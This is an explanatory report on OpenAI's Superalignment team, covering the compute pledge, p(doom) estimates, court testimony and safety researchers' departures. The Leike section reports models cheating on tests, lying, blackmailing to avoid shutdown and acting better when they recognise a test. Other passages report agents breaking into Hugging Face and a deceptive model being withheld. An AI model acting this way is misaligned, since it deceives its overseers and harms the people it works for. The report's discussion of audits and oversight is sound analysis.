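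The 15 percent figure is much lower than the earlier 46 percent, but the two cover different periods. The earlier figure covers the ten years after powerful AI arrives, while the newer one runs from the date of the statement to September 2029, whether or not such AI exists by then. The newer figures also imply that the risk is growing, because a total of 15 percent requires an average risk of about 6 percent in each of the second and third years if the world gets through the first. One reader thought Christiano had softened his tone because he was becoming a director, while another found the statement stark by his usual standards.

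Sutskever does not appear to have published a probability. *If Anyone Builds It* represents his view with the Superalignment announcement's passage on disempowerment and extinction, which contains no probability. Leike co-wrote the announcement, so the passage is equally good evidence of his opinion, and it is clearer than his 10 to 90 percent range.

For comparison, the same site cites a 2022 survey of 738 people who attended the academic AI conferences NeurIPS and ICML. Of those who answered, 48 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that the outcome of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Slightly more than half gave a figure below Leike's range. He was more worried than the typical respondent, but his view was common in his field. Kokotajlo's estimate was well above 10 percent.

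| Person or group | Date | Position at the time | Outcome | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | July 2023 | Co-lead of the Superalignment team | "A very bad outcome" | None given | More than 10 and less than 90 percent, in Wiblin's words |
| Kokotajlo | 2023 | Governance researcher at OpenAI | "AI doom" | None given | 70 percent |
| Christiano | April 2023 | Alignment Research Center, two years after leaving OpenAI | Most humans die | Ten years from powerful AI | 20 percent |
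| Christiano | April 2023 | The same | Future irreversibly damaged | Ten years from powerful AI | 46 percent |
| Christiano | September 2026 | New member of the OpenAI Foundation board | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4 percent; 15 percent |
| Conference survey | 2022 | AI researchers | "Extremely bad" | None given | 48 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent |

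Only Leike was on the Superalignment team when he gave his answer, so these figures cannot show what the team as a whole believed. Averaging them would combine estimates of different disasters over different periods.

### What Leike thought at Anthropic

Leike has not publicly revised the range, but *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), published in January 2026, describes in detail how his confidence had changed. He recalled getting "pretty nervous" in early 2025, enough to write an internal memo about it at Anthropic. Developers were relying more on reinforcement learning, and the resulting models behaved in worrying ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most models in one kind of experiment were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He feared that more of this training would produce models that had harmful goals and hid them.

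By the end of the year, Leike thought the memo had aged badly. His main evidence came from automated audits, in which one AI agent tries to make the model under test misbehave, for example by telling it that its developers will shut it down unless it harms someone. Another model then judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better again in November. Models may behave well because they recognise a test, but Leike's team estimated that this explained little of the improvement. He called these audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

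"This is the most optimistic I've been about alignment," Leike wrote. He still considered aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem, because people could read and understand what current models produced but would eventually be unable to. His plan was still the one he had described to Wiblin, which depended on an automated researcher. He now thought that researcher was in sight, with Claude already writing almost all of his team's research code.

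According to the post, Anthropic had also spent much of 2025 trying to help people supervise AI on difficult tasks without clear right answers, and had not made much progress. This was bad news for the 2023 plan because alignment research is often such a task. Leike suggested ways around the problem, such as having models try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results many times.

A commenter replied that closely related models are likely to make the same mistakes, so one would not catch another's. If each of five independent checkers has a 20 percent chance of missing a flaw, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they all miss the same flaws, the failure rate stays at 20 percent, and the extra checks only create false confidence.

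Some of Leike's colleagues sounded less hopeful. One adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* from an internal Anthropic document and thanked Leike for discussing it. That colleague also thought most current models were pretty well aligned, so people can agree about today's models and still differ about later ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was the employee whose extinction estimate of more than 10 percent made headlines in September 2026. Axios reported that he also said the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control.

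Leike went from optimism about alignment in 2023 to nervousness in early 2025 and stronger optimism by January 2026. His overall estimate of the risk may have moved differently. He also wrote in his January post that AI had begun to improve itself and that there might not be much time left to align superintelligence, so he could have thought alignment was easier while also thinking there was less time to solve it. The post came six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Christiano, writing after that summer, thought recent incidents had shown that misaligned agents were more than a theoretical possibility. Leike may also have changed his mind since January.

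### Whether the range explains his resignation

Leike accepted Wiblin's range almost ten months before he resigned from OpenAI. In the same interview, he recruited for the team and described AI laboratories as among the best places to do alignment research. He evidently wanted to work at OpenAI even though he thought AI might well end very badly, so that belief alone cannot explain why he left.

Leike's estimate might have risen in those months without outsiders knowing, since even a rise from 20 to 60 percent would have stayed within his range. But the only loss of confidence he describes in his 2026 post came in early 2025, after he had left OpenAI. He also took up the same kind of work at another company that builds frontier models, which he would have been unlikely to do if he had come to think alignment was hopeless.

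The size of a person's p(doom) is a poor guide to whether they will join OpenAI, stay or leave, because people with serious fears have done all three. Kokotajlo gave his 70 percent estimate while he worked there. Christiano thought there was a 15 percent chance of losing control within three years, and he joined the board because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk. A person's estimate still matters as background, since someone who put the risk at one in a million would be unlikely to resign over safety.

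Leike cited a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over the company's "core priorities" (Fortune, 2024). Wiblin had raised a similar concern in 2023, asking what would happen if Leike told his colleagues he was really scared and they ignored him for commercial reasons or because of internal politics. Leike replied that the decision would not be up to him. He pointed to OpenAI's internal safety reviews and to the nonprofit board, which could refuse to release a model even when there was a commercial reason to release it. The board fired Altman three months after the episode came out, and he returned within days.

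Events like these can raise a person's estimate without any new discovery about alignment. Someone might put the risk at 15 percent if the leading companies try hard and 50 percent if they do not. If that person is 80 percent sure that the companies will try hard, their overall estimate is 22 percent. If their confidence falls to 30 percent, the estimate rises to about 40 percent. Both totals lie within the range that Leike accepted. If something like this happened to him, what he saw at OpenAI caused both his resignation and a higher p(doom).

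## What the Superalignment team was promised and what it received

After he resigned, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had promised a fifth of its compute to the problem the team was working on. OpenAI may well have broken that promise, but it had worded the promise so loosely that the low figures reported in the press do not prove a breach.

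### The wording of the pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. In the summary at the top of the same page, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute secured so far "to this effort", without mentioning the four years.

OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date", so compute it bought after July 2023 did not count. The sentence is easy to misread because "over the next four years" can seem to go with "secured". The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a far bigger commitment: a fifth of everything the company would obtain by 2027.

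Leike told Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours that "secured" meant all the compute OpenAI had access to at the time plus everything it had placed purchase orders for. Wiblin suggested that such a new team must have an extremely large amount of compute per person. Leike disagreed with this framing because the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his team might develop a method, and another team that was good at running things at scale might then use much of the compute.

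This matches the announcement, in which OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. Compute for the separate work of making products like ChatGPT safer should not count towards the 20 percent. That boundary would be hard to draw, though, because a method for catching a chatbot's lies might also be useful on a superintelligence.

OpenAI's promise set an amount and a deadline but no schedule. According to one of Kahn's sources, the company never told the team whether it would provide 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

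### The arithmetic

These readings differ by a factor of four. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year, where one unit is a year's use of some fixed number of chips. If the company meant a fifth of those chips for the whole four years, it owed the team 20 units a year, but if it meant 20 units in total, spread evenly over the four years, it owed 5 a year.

Suppose OpenAI keeps buying chips until it has 300 units a year. Five units would then be less than 2 percent of its compute, and the company would still have kept the promise under the second reading.

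| Reading of the pledge | Units owed in the first year | Units owed over four years | First-year amount as a share of 100 units | The same amount as a share of 300 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the secured chips for all four years | 20 | 80 | 20% | 6.7% |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5 | 20 | 5% | 1.7% |
| 20 units in total, mostly in the fourth year | 1 | 20 | 1% | 0.3% |

A low share of OpenAI's current compute therefore doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. The share would fall whenever it opened a data centre, even if alignment researchers kept all their chips.

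Leike's definition of "secured" can also make the team's share look worse, because some of the 100 units were on order in July 2023. If only 50 were running during the first year, 5 units would have been 10 percent of the compute in use, and a share of 1 or 2 percent would fall much further short than it does in the table.

To determine whether OpenAI kept its promise, someone would have to divide all the compute it has spent on aligning superintelligence since July 2023, in any team, by the compute it had secured by that month. The Superalignment team lasted a little over ten months. If the promised compute were 20 units delivered evenly over four years, about 4.3 units would have been due by the time the team ended. If OpenAI had always meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, nobody could show a breach until that year ends in July 2027.

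For technical reasons, a sensible plan could have used little compute in 2023 and a great deal in 2026. Leike told Wiblin that no existing alignment method was ready to run at scale. He expected to want an enormous amount of compute once the team had an automated alignment researcher, because it could then run many copies.

Even so, the team needed to get chips in the early years, when it had a good use for them. Leike expected it would, telling Wiblin he was "pretty confident" that with a good plan the team could make a strong case for a lot more compute than the 20 percent. He also took the pledge as a sign that OpenAI was serious, since nobody had forced the company to make it.

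### What Kahn's sources described

Kahn's article appeared in Fortune on 21 May 2024, days after the team ended. His half-dozen sources described how OpenAI allocated its chips. Each team had a regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects.

The sources said the Superalignment team's regular budget was far below 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and the company did not respond to Kahn's questions.

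All the sources agreed that the team never got anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, which is the right total to measure against. But on an even schedule, the team would have been due only 4.3 percent after ten months. Kahn doesn't say how much the team received, so it could have been 4 percent or 0.4 percent.

The refusals are better evidence than the missing 20 percent that OpenAI withheld compute the team was ready to use. If the team had not been ready, it would have made few requests for OpenAI to refuse. One source said that the shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, although it did publish a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for people, who would one day have to supervise an AI smarter than themselves.

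OpenAI may have been refusing other teams' requests for chips too. Kahn doesn't report how often other research teams asked for extra chips or how often they got them, and in 2023 most AI companies wanted more chips than they could buy. But the Superalignment team had a public promise and might have expected to do better than the others. If it had to compete for chips on the same terms, the promise did very little for it.

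Leike had told Wiblin that the fair comparison was with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, and that the new commitment was much more than three times as large. Most of the old alignment team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), so the old team's compute would be a natural baseline. Twice that amount would still have been well short of what Leike expected.

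### The New Yorker's figure

In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, the magazine reported that the team received only 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed the article, including its findings on alignment at OpenAI, in the Lawfare podcast episode *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*.

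The summary doesn't include the total from which the percentage was calculated, so it is unclear how much of the promised compute the team was receiving. If the percentage is a share of all the compute OpenAI was using at the time, the team could have been receiving exactly what an even schedule required. In the invented example, 5 units out of 300 is 1.7 percent, which is within the reported range. But that would require OpenAI's compute to have tripled within months of the pledge. If the percentage is instead a yearly share of the compute secured by July 2023, the team was getting 1 or 2 units a year, which is 20 to 40 percent of the 5 units an even schedule required.

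The figures "1 to 2 percent" and "20 percent" imply that OpenAI delivered at most a tenth of what it promised, but only if the promise was for a fifth of the chips every year and both percentages refer to the same total.

### How much the anonymous sources can establish

Six people told Kahn much the same story, which is fairly good evidence that the team asked for chips and often didn't get them. They had reason to be angry, because they were close to a team that the company had just shut down. But they also talked to him despite fearing that they would lose their jobs, their vested equity or both, and asked him not to name them for that reason. Leike had also complained about compute under his own name.

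The agreement between the two investigations is weaker confirmation than it might seem, because Farrow and Marantz may have spoken to some of the same people as Kahn, and colleagues can share a mistaken idea of what they were owed. A researcher on the team would know about refused requests but might well not know how much compute OpenAI had on order in July 2023, or how much other teams later spent on related work.

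Only OpenAI has the figures for how much compute the team received. The team very likely got less than it wanted and less than its leaders had expected. It is fairly likely that the team also fell behind an even schedule, but nobody outside the company can say by how much, or whether OpenAI's leaders ever intended an even schedule.

### How the team lost its advocate

Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments over compute. He was a founder, the chief scientist and a board member. He used up that capital in November 2023 by trying to remove the chief executive.

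Sutskever described how this happened in a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A LessWrong member posted parts of it as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Sutskever said he had discussed Altman's conduct with three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and that one or all of them then asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo using a form of disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

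On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He told a lawyer that he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action.

Sutskever told the lawyers that he hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about Altman's firing. He also thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. When the staff rebelled, he changed sides and signed a letter calling for Altman's return. At the trial in May 2026, he said he had done this to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

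Kahn's sources told him that after late November Sutskever had no access to the Superalignment team's work and no part in directing it, disputing some press reports that he continued to lead the team remotely that winter. Sutskever's absence left Leike, who was neither a founder nor a board member, to argue for chips with the executives who were refusing them.

### Did the shortage begin with the crisis?

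Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortages got worse after the board crisis. Another disagreed and said the team had faced them from the beginning.

How to judge the July promise depends on which account of the shortage is right. If it began in November, OpenAI's leaders may have meant the promise when they made it and lost interest after Sutskever, the team's co-leader, tried to fire Altman. That would be petty, or perhaps just the ordinary result of the team losing a powerful advocate. If the team was short of compute from the first weeks, the company was failing to provide it while Sutskever was still on the board and on good enough terms with its leaders to argue for it. That would raise more doubt about whether anyone had ever planned how to deliver the 20 percent.

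The two accounts may also both be true, since the team could have been short of chips in August and the shortage could have worsened by January. Quarterly budgets from the second half of 2023 would show whether one account is right or both are.

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year" before November 2023, waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He was therefore considering it by about November 2022, eight months before OpenAI announced the Superalignment team. This makes it unlikely that he turned against Altman because his team was not getting its chips, which is a popular explanation. A fight over compute might have added to his reasons, but it can't have been the first.

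Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo but, according to Kahn's sources, took part in the decisions to turn down his team's requests for chips. Her role also makes it harder to describe the dispute over resources as a safety camp fighting Altman, since an executive could distrust him and still think the chips were more useful elsewhere.

### What the court record says about safety

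Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the company's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Several former OpenAI leaders testified under oath, which makes their evidence more valuable than anonymous remarks to a reporter, but Musk's lawyers chose many of the questions to make Altman look untrustworthy. The judge told the lawyers early on that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", ABC News reported.

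Safety came up mostly in connection with Altman's honesty. One section of Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about the DSB, an internal safety board that reviewed new models. The alleged lie concerned what Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, thought about having the board review GPT-4 Turbo, a faster version of GPT-4. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he had never asked Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. Everything in the section came from Murati, and he had believed her. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

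That seriously weakens the memo as evidence on safety. But Murati herself later testified, in a recorded deposition played at the trial, that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. This appears to be the same episode, and she was a party to the conversation. Her testimony supports the charge that Altman misinformed her about a safety review, but it does not show that the model was dangerous.

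Musk's lawyers told a version of the same story to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom they were paying $1,500 an hour. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model later proved safe. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, notes that he was assuming the lawyers would prove what they told him, so his opinion is not evidence that the events happened.

Most of the other complaints were about management. Murati was worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Fortune reported Toner's testimony that the firing had no single cause and that the directors objected to a pattern involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. Sutskever complained in his memo, among other things, that Altman had told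 him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever had a personal stake in this complaint because he thought Altman was setting the colleague against him.

Safety had something to do with it. In 2023, Leike had relied on the nonprofit board's power to block a release, and a board can use that power only if its members know what is going on. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", at a time when she thought the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. At the trial, Sutskever said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he included the creation of safe AGI among such goals, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

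The directors' quarrel with Altman was partly about safety, in that they no longer trusted the information they needed to oversee it. Their testimony gives little support to the theory that they fired him because they thought AI was more dangerous than he did.

Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Toner answered, in effect, that this would be consistent with the mission, Sutskever recalled in his deposition. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. He was also very unhappy about a proposal that weekend for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, which the other directors viewed more favourably. Although he was in charge of preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone, he evidently still thought the world was better off with an independent OpenAI.

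When the lawyers asked Sutskever why he left in May 2024, he said he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company. He did not mention compute or safety. He still owned a stake in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying for his lawyers, which might have encouraged him to be tactful. But he does not seem to have held back much, since in the same deposition he confirmed that he had considered Altman a habitual liar and had wanted him fired.

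The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict does not settle the question about compute, because Musk's case was about the nonprofit mission rather than the 20 percent pledge.

### May 2024

Sutskever's departure became public in the middle of the week of 13 May 2024. Leike published his posts criticising the company that Friday, 17 May. Between then and the following Tuesday, when Kahn's article came out, OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them within the company.

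The May 2024 date for the end of the Superalignment team is reliable because Kahn reported it that month, but one piece of testimony appears to contradict it. Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that managers told her at the end of 2024 that they were going to dissolve her team and that the Superalignment team would also be disbanded. Campbell may have been thinking of people who were still doing similar work, or she or the reporter may have confused two events.

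Her evidence is more useful on what happened to people after OpenAI closed a safety team. She said the company gave them the chance to find other jobs there, but she left because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. She thought OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve without that work. She also disagreed with the company's lawyers about compute. On cross-examination she accepted that commercial products needed a lot of it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Leike would probably have disagreed, since his plan depended on huge amounts of compute.

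Reassigning the 25 researchers did not necessarily end their research. OpenAI had pledged compute to a problem that it always expected several teams to work on, and some of the 25 may have continued the same projects under new managers. But the reassignment removed the only group whose whole job was aligning systems that did not yet exist. It also made the pledge harder to check, because any compute for the problem would now be spread across the budgets of teams with other work.

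### Altman and Brockman's reply

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X. According to Kahn, who quotes the reply, they thanked him for everything he had done for OpenAI and said the company had to "keep elevating" its safety work as the stakes rose with "each new model". They called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step", along with "world-class security, and harmony of safety and capabilities". They also thought that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward".

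In the passages Kahn quotes, they neither deny that the team had gone short of chips nor mention the 20 percent.

Kahn took the reply to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing, and less on theoretical ways of making later models safe. That is probably a fair reading of what Altman and Brockman wanted, but it is less fair to the team, because Leike and Sutskever had proposed experiments. They planned to train misaligned models on purpose to test whether their methods would catch them, and they wrote in the announcement that the models of the time were good enough to study many of the problems empirically. The disagreement was over which models the experiments should help with. Altman and Brockman wrote about "each new model", while the team was meant to prepare for models several generations away.

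The phrase about harmony fits what Altman had said at the StrictlyVC event in January 2023, when he called work on safety and work on capabilities "almost the same thing". Someone who believes that has little reason to reserve a fifth of the chips for alignment, because on that view improving the next model also makes it safer. The reason to reserve them is much stronger if, as Leike and Sutskever wrote, current methods will stop working on superintelligence. The compute dispute may therefore have been about research strategy as well as about whether to put safety or products first, and the leaders could have refused the team's requests without thinking that they were neglecting safety, although they had committed the company to a specific number.

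Disbanding the team did not cancel the pledge, since OpenAI had promised the compute for work on the problem and the four years end in July 2027. By then, the promised amount may be a small share of OpenAI's compute. If the compute it had secured in 2023 was 100 units, the 20 units promised would be 2 percent of a single year's supply for a company with ten times as much. OpenAI could therefore technically keep its promise three years after disbanding the team that had asked for the chips.

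## What departing researchers said about their reasons

Leike first announced his departure from OpenAI with the words "I resigned." In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, Piper (2024) described several days of guessing about whether the company had forced him out or he was protesting against some secret project. On Friday 17 May 2024 he gave his reasons in a series of posts on X, and the shortage of compute was only one of his complaints.

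### Leike's thread, claim by claim

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. This is a claim about conduct, and its truth does not depend on how likely a disaster is.

Leike's claim about compute is also about how OpenAI acted. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months, which places the trouble mostly after the board crisis of November 2023. Most of Kahn's sources also thought it got worse after the crisis.

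His best-known complaint was about a longer period. He wrote that safety culture and processes had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products". The complaint covers more than alignment research, since a company's safety processes include how it tests and releases its current models. He named no product, but OpenAI had demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT that Monday.

"The past years" is a little awkward for him because it includes the summer of 2023, when he was recruiting for his team on a podcast and recommending AI laboratories as places to do alignment research. He may have tolerated the culture because he expected the promised compute to make up for it, or a bad winter may have changed how he saw the earlier years.

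Leike wrote much less about the danger itself. He called building machines smarter than people inherently dangerous, and TechYes quotes him as writing that "we are long overdue in getting incredibly serious about the implications of AGI". He gave no probability and did not write that the danger had grown or that he had seen something alarming in a model. He had already put his name to a warning about extinction in July 2023, so the thread gives little reason to think he left because his view of the risk had changed.

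Altman replied that he was sad to see Leike go and that the company had more work to do, CNBC reported. The next day Brockman posted a longer answer from them both, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. It began with what OpenAI had done to raise awareness of the risks of AGI, including calling for international governance "before such calls were popular". This didn't address Leike's accusation that they put products first inside the company, since leaders can do that while also warning the public about risk. They also cited OpenAI's work on assessing models for catastrophic risks, which is a better answer because it concerns something the company did.

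### Sutskever's farewell

In his message of 14 May, Sutskever called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous". With Altman, Brockman and Murati in charge and his successor Pachocki leading research, he wrote, he was confident that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial". In the fullest version of the message, on Okay.ng, he also called working with them an honour and a privilege.

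Ilya Sutskever's farewell message expressed confidence in OpenAI and contained no complaint about safety. Fortune (2024) took it to mean that he was leaving to work on his own project. The same article mentions the slogan "What did Ilya see?", which spread after he voted to fire Altman and implied that he had found something frightening at OpenAI. Neither his farewell message nor his later testimony supports that theory.

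There is reason to doubt Sutskever's praise for Altman. The previous autumn, he had written a memo to help the board remove Altman, accusing him of a consistent pattern of lying. He may have changed his mind by May, but he may also have been polite, and OpenAI's standard exit terms still forbade criticism that week. His stated reason for leaving is better supported, because he gave much the same one under oath in 2025, when he described a vision that suited a new company.

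### Aschenbrenner's disputed dismissal

OpenAI fired two researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Leopold Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov had spent time on it before moving to research on reasoning. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever.

Aschenbrenner gave his version that June on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said he had written an internal memo about weaknesses in OpenAI's security and raised the matter with the board, and that human resources gave him a formal warning. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that he also said he was questioned about his team's "loyalty to the company". In remarks quoted by NDTV, he said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on preparedness, safety and security that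 he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He denied that it contained anything sensitive.

Zvi Mowshowitz added in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding the board's resignation. He noted that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week, but rightly warned readers that they were hearing one side. A company can fire someone for a real breach of confidentiality and also want them gone for other reasons, and outsiders would have to see the document to know how serious the breach was. Aschenbrenner's worry about security has some independent support from a colleague who had left two months before him.

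### Saunders before the Senate

That colleague was William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, first on the alignment team and then on its successor, the Superalignment team. He resigned on 15 February 2024, according to Marcus's *What former employees of OpenAI are worried about*. On 17 September he testified before the Senate subcommittee that had questioned Altman sixteen months earlier.

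Saunders told senators in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He said the company had pioneered some of the testing for dangerous capabilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He thought it plausible that somebody could build AGI in as little as three years, and said nobody knew how to keep such systems safe and under control.

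His reason for resigning was narrower than this list. He had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". He also criticised the whole industry, whose incentives he thought favoured speed, and asked for outside testing and legal protection for whistleblowers. He told Marcus that current AI was not all that scary, but that he worried about how any company would handle a model that did pose major risks. Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* reported that he said on a podcast that he did not want to end up working for "the Titanic of AI".

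Saunders also told the Senate that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". This describes Leike's departure well but Sutskever's poorly, because Sutskever had been away from the team's work for months and has never given compute as his reason for leaving. Saunders left three months before either of them, so he was no longer at OpenAI for some of the events he described.

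### Kokotajlo, who gave up his equity

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance, not on the Superalignment team. Before he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he already thought disaster was 70 percent likely. He told Vox that he quit because he had gradually stopped trusting the company's leaders to handle AGI responsibly, as Kahn also reported.

That August he also told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish work on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond. He suspected that others had resigned because they shared his belief that the company was fairly close to AGI and unprepared for it, but he said he could not speak for all of them.

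He and Saunders then wrote jointly to California's governor, criticising OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a state AI safety bill. Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill* quotes their explanation that they had "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop its AI systems". Saunders thought the opposition fit a pattern of OpenAI praising regulation in public and resisting it in practice. OpenAI said it opposed the bill because rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government.

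### Schulman, Brundage and Adler

John Schulman, a co-founder who had supported Altman in the board crisis, took over Leike's responsibilities in May 2024 and left for Anthropic in August. He wrote publicly that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and he denied that OpenAI had failed to support alignment research. He is the only person who held Leike's job and publicly contradicted Leike's complaint, although he held it for less than three months. He later left Anthropic and joined Murati's new company in February 2025.

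Miles Brundage was OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness and was never on the Superalignment team. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that he resigned in October 2024, while leading a team that worked on policies for the company and society. Brundage wanted to be independent and to publish more freely. He accepted that a company must restrict some of what its staff publish, but found that the restrictions had become too much. He also wrote of "gaps" in readiness for AGI, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. His departure seems to have been friendly, since OpenAI offered to support his later work. Some observers linked it to reports that the company was about to restructure for its investors, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection.

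Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for about four years outside the Superalignment team, left in November 2024 and announced it on X in January 2025. He wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development, and he blamed a race in which labs that cut corners put pressure on even the responsible ones. Like the other departing researchers, he was describing how companies behave, but he came closer than they did to giving the danger itself as his reason.

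### Robinson and "trial and error"

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's Safety Systems team around the start of October 2026, more than two years after the Superalignment team ended. In three and a half years at the company, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier models and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. He wrote in an essay for The Atlantic that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it rushed from one launch to the next, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express.

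Robinson criticized iterative deployment, which Altman had called the best way to make AI safe. He argued that a company that releases systems, finds the problems and then strengthens its safeguards will fail from time to time, and that the failures get bigger as models become more capable. In his view, a method that was tolerable for a chatbot therefore becomes intolerable for agents that can break into other companies' servers. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. He also wanted new science, before anyone builds much more capable systems, to ensure that models "make safe choices when we aren't looking", as Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him.

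OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reported that days earlier OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. The cancellation supports OpenAI's claim but only partly answers Robinson, who objected to a routine that finds such problems late. Altman himself had conceded in September that the laboratories' policies paid too little attention to what happens during development.

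### Counting the reasons

| Person | On the Superalignment team | Departure | Size of the risk | Distrust of leaders or culture | Resources | Freedom to publish | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | Yes | Resigned, February 2024 | | Yes | Cited for the team | | |
| Aschenbrenner | Yes | Dismissed, April 2024 | | | | | Alleged leak; he blames his security memo |
| Kokotajlo | No | Resigned, 2024 | | Yes | | Added later | |
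| Sutskever | Yes, co-lead | Resigned, May 2024 | | | | | New project |
| Leike | Yes, co-lead | Resigned, May 2024 | | Yes | Yes | | |
| Schulman | No | Resigned, August 2024 | | | | | Hands-on alignment work |
| Brundage | No | Resigned, October 2024 | | | | Yes | Independence |
| Adler | No | Resigned, November 2024 | Yes | | | | Race between laboratories |
| Robinson | No | Resigned, autumn 2026 | | Yes | | | |

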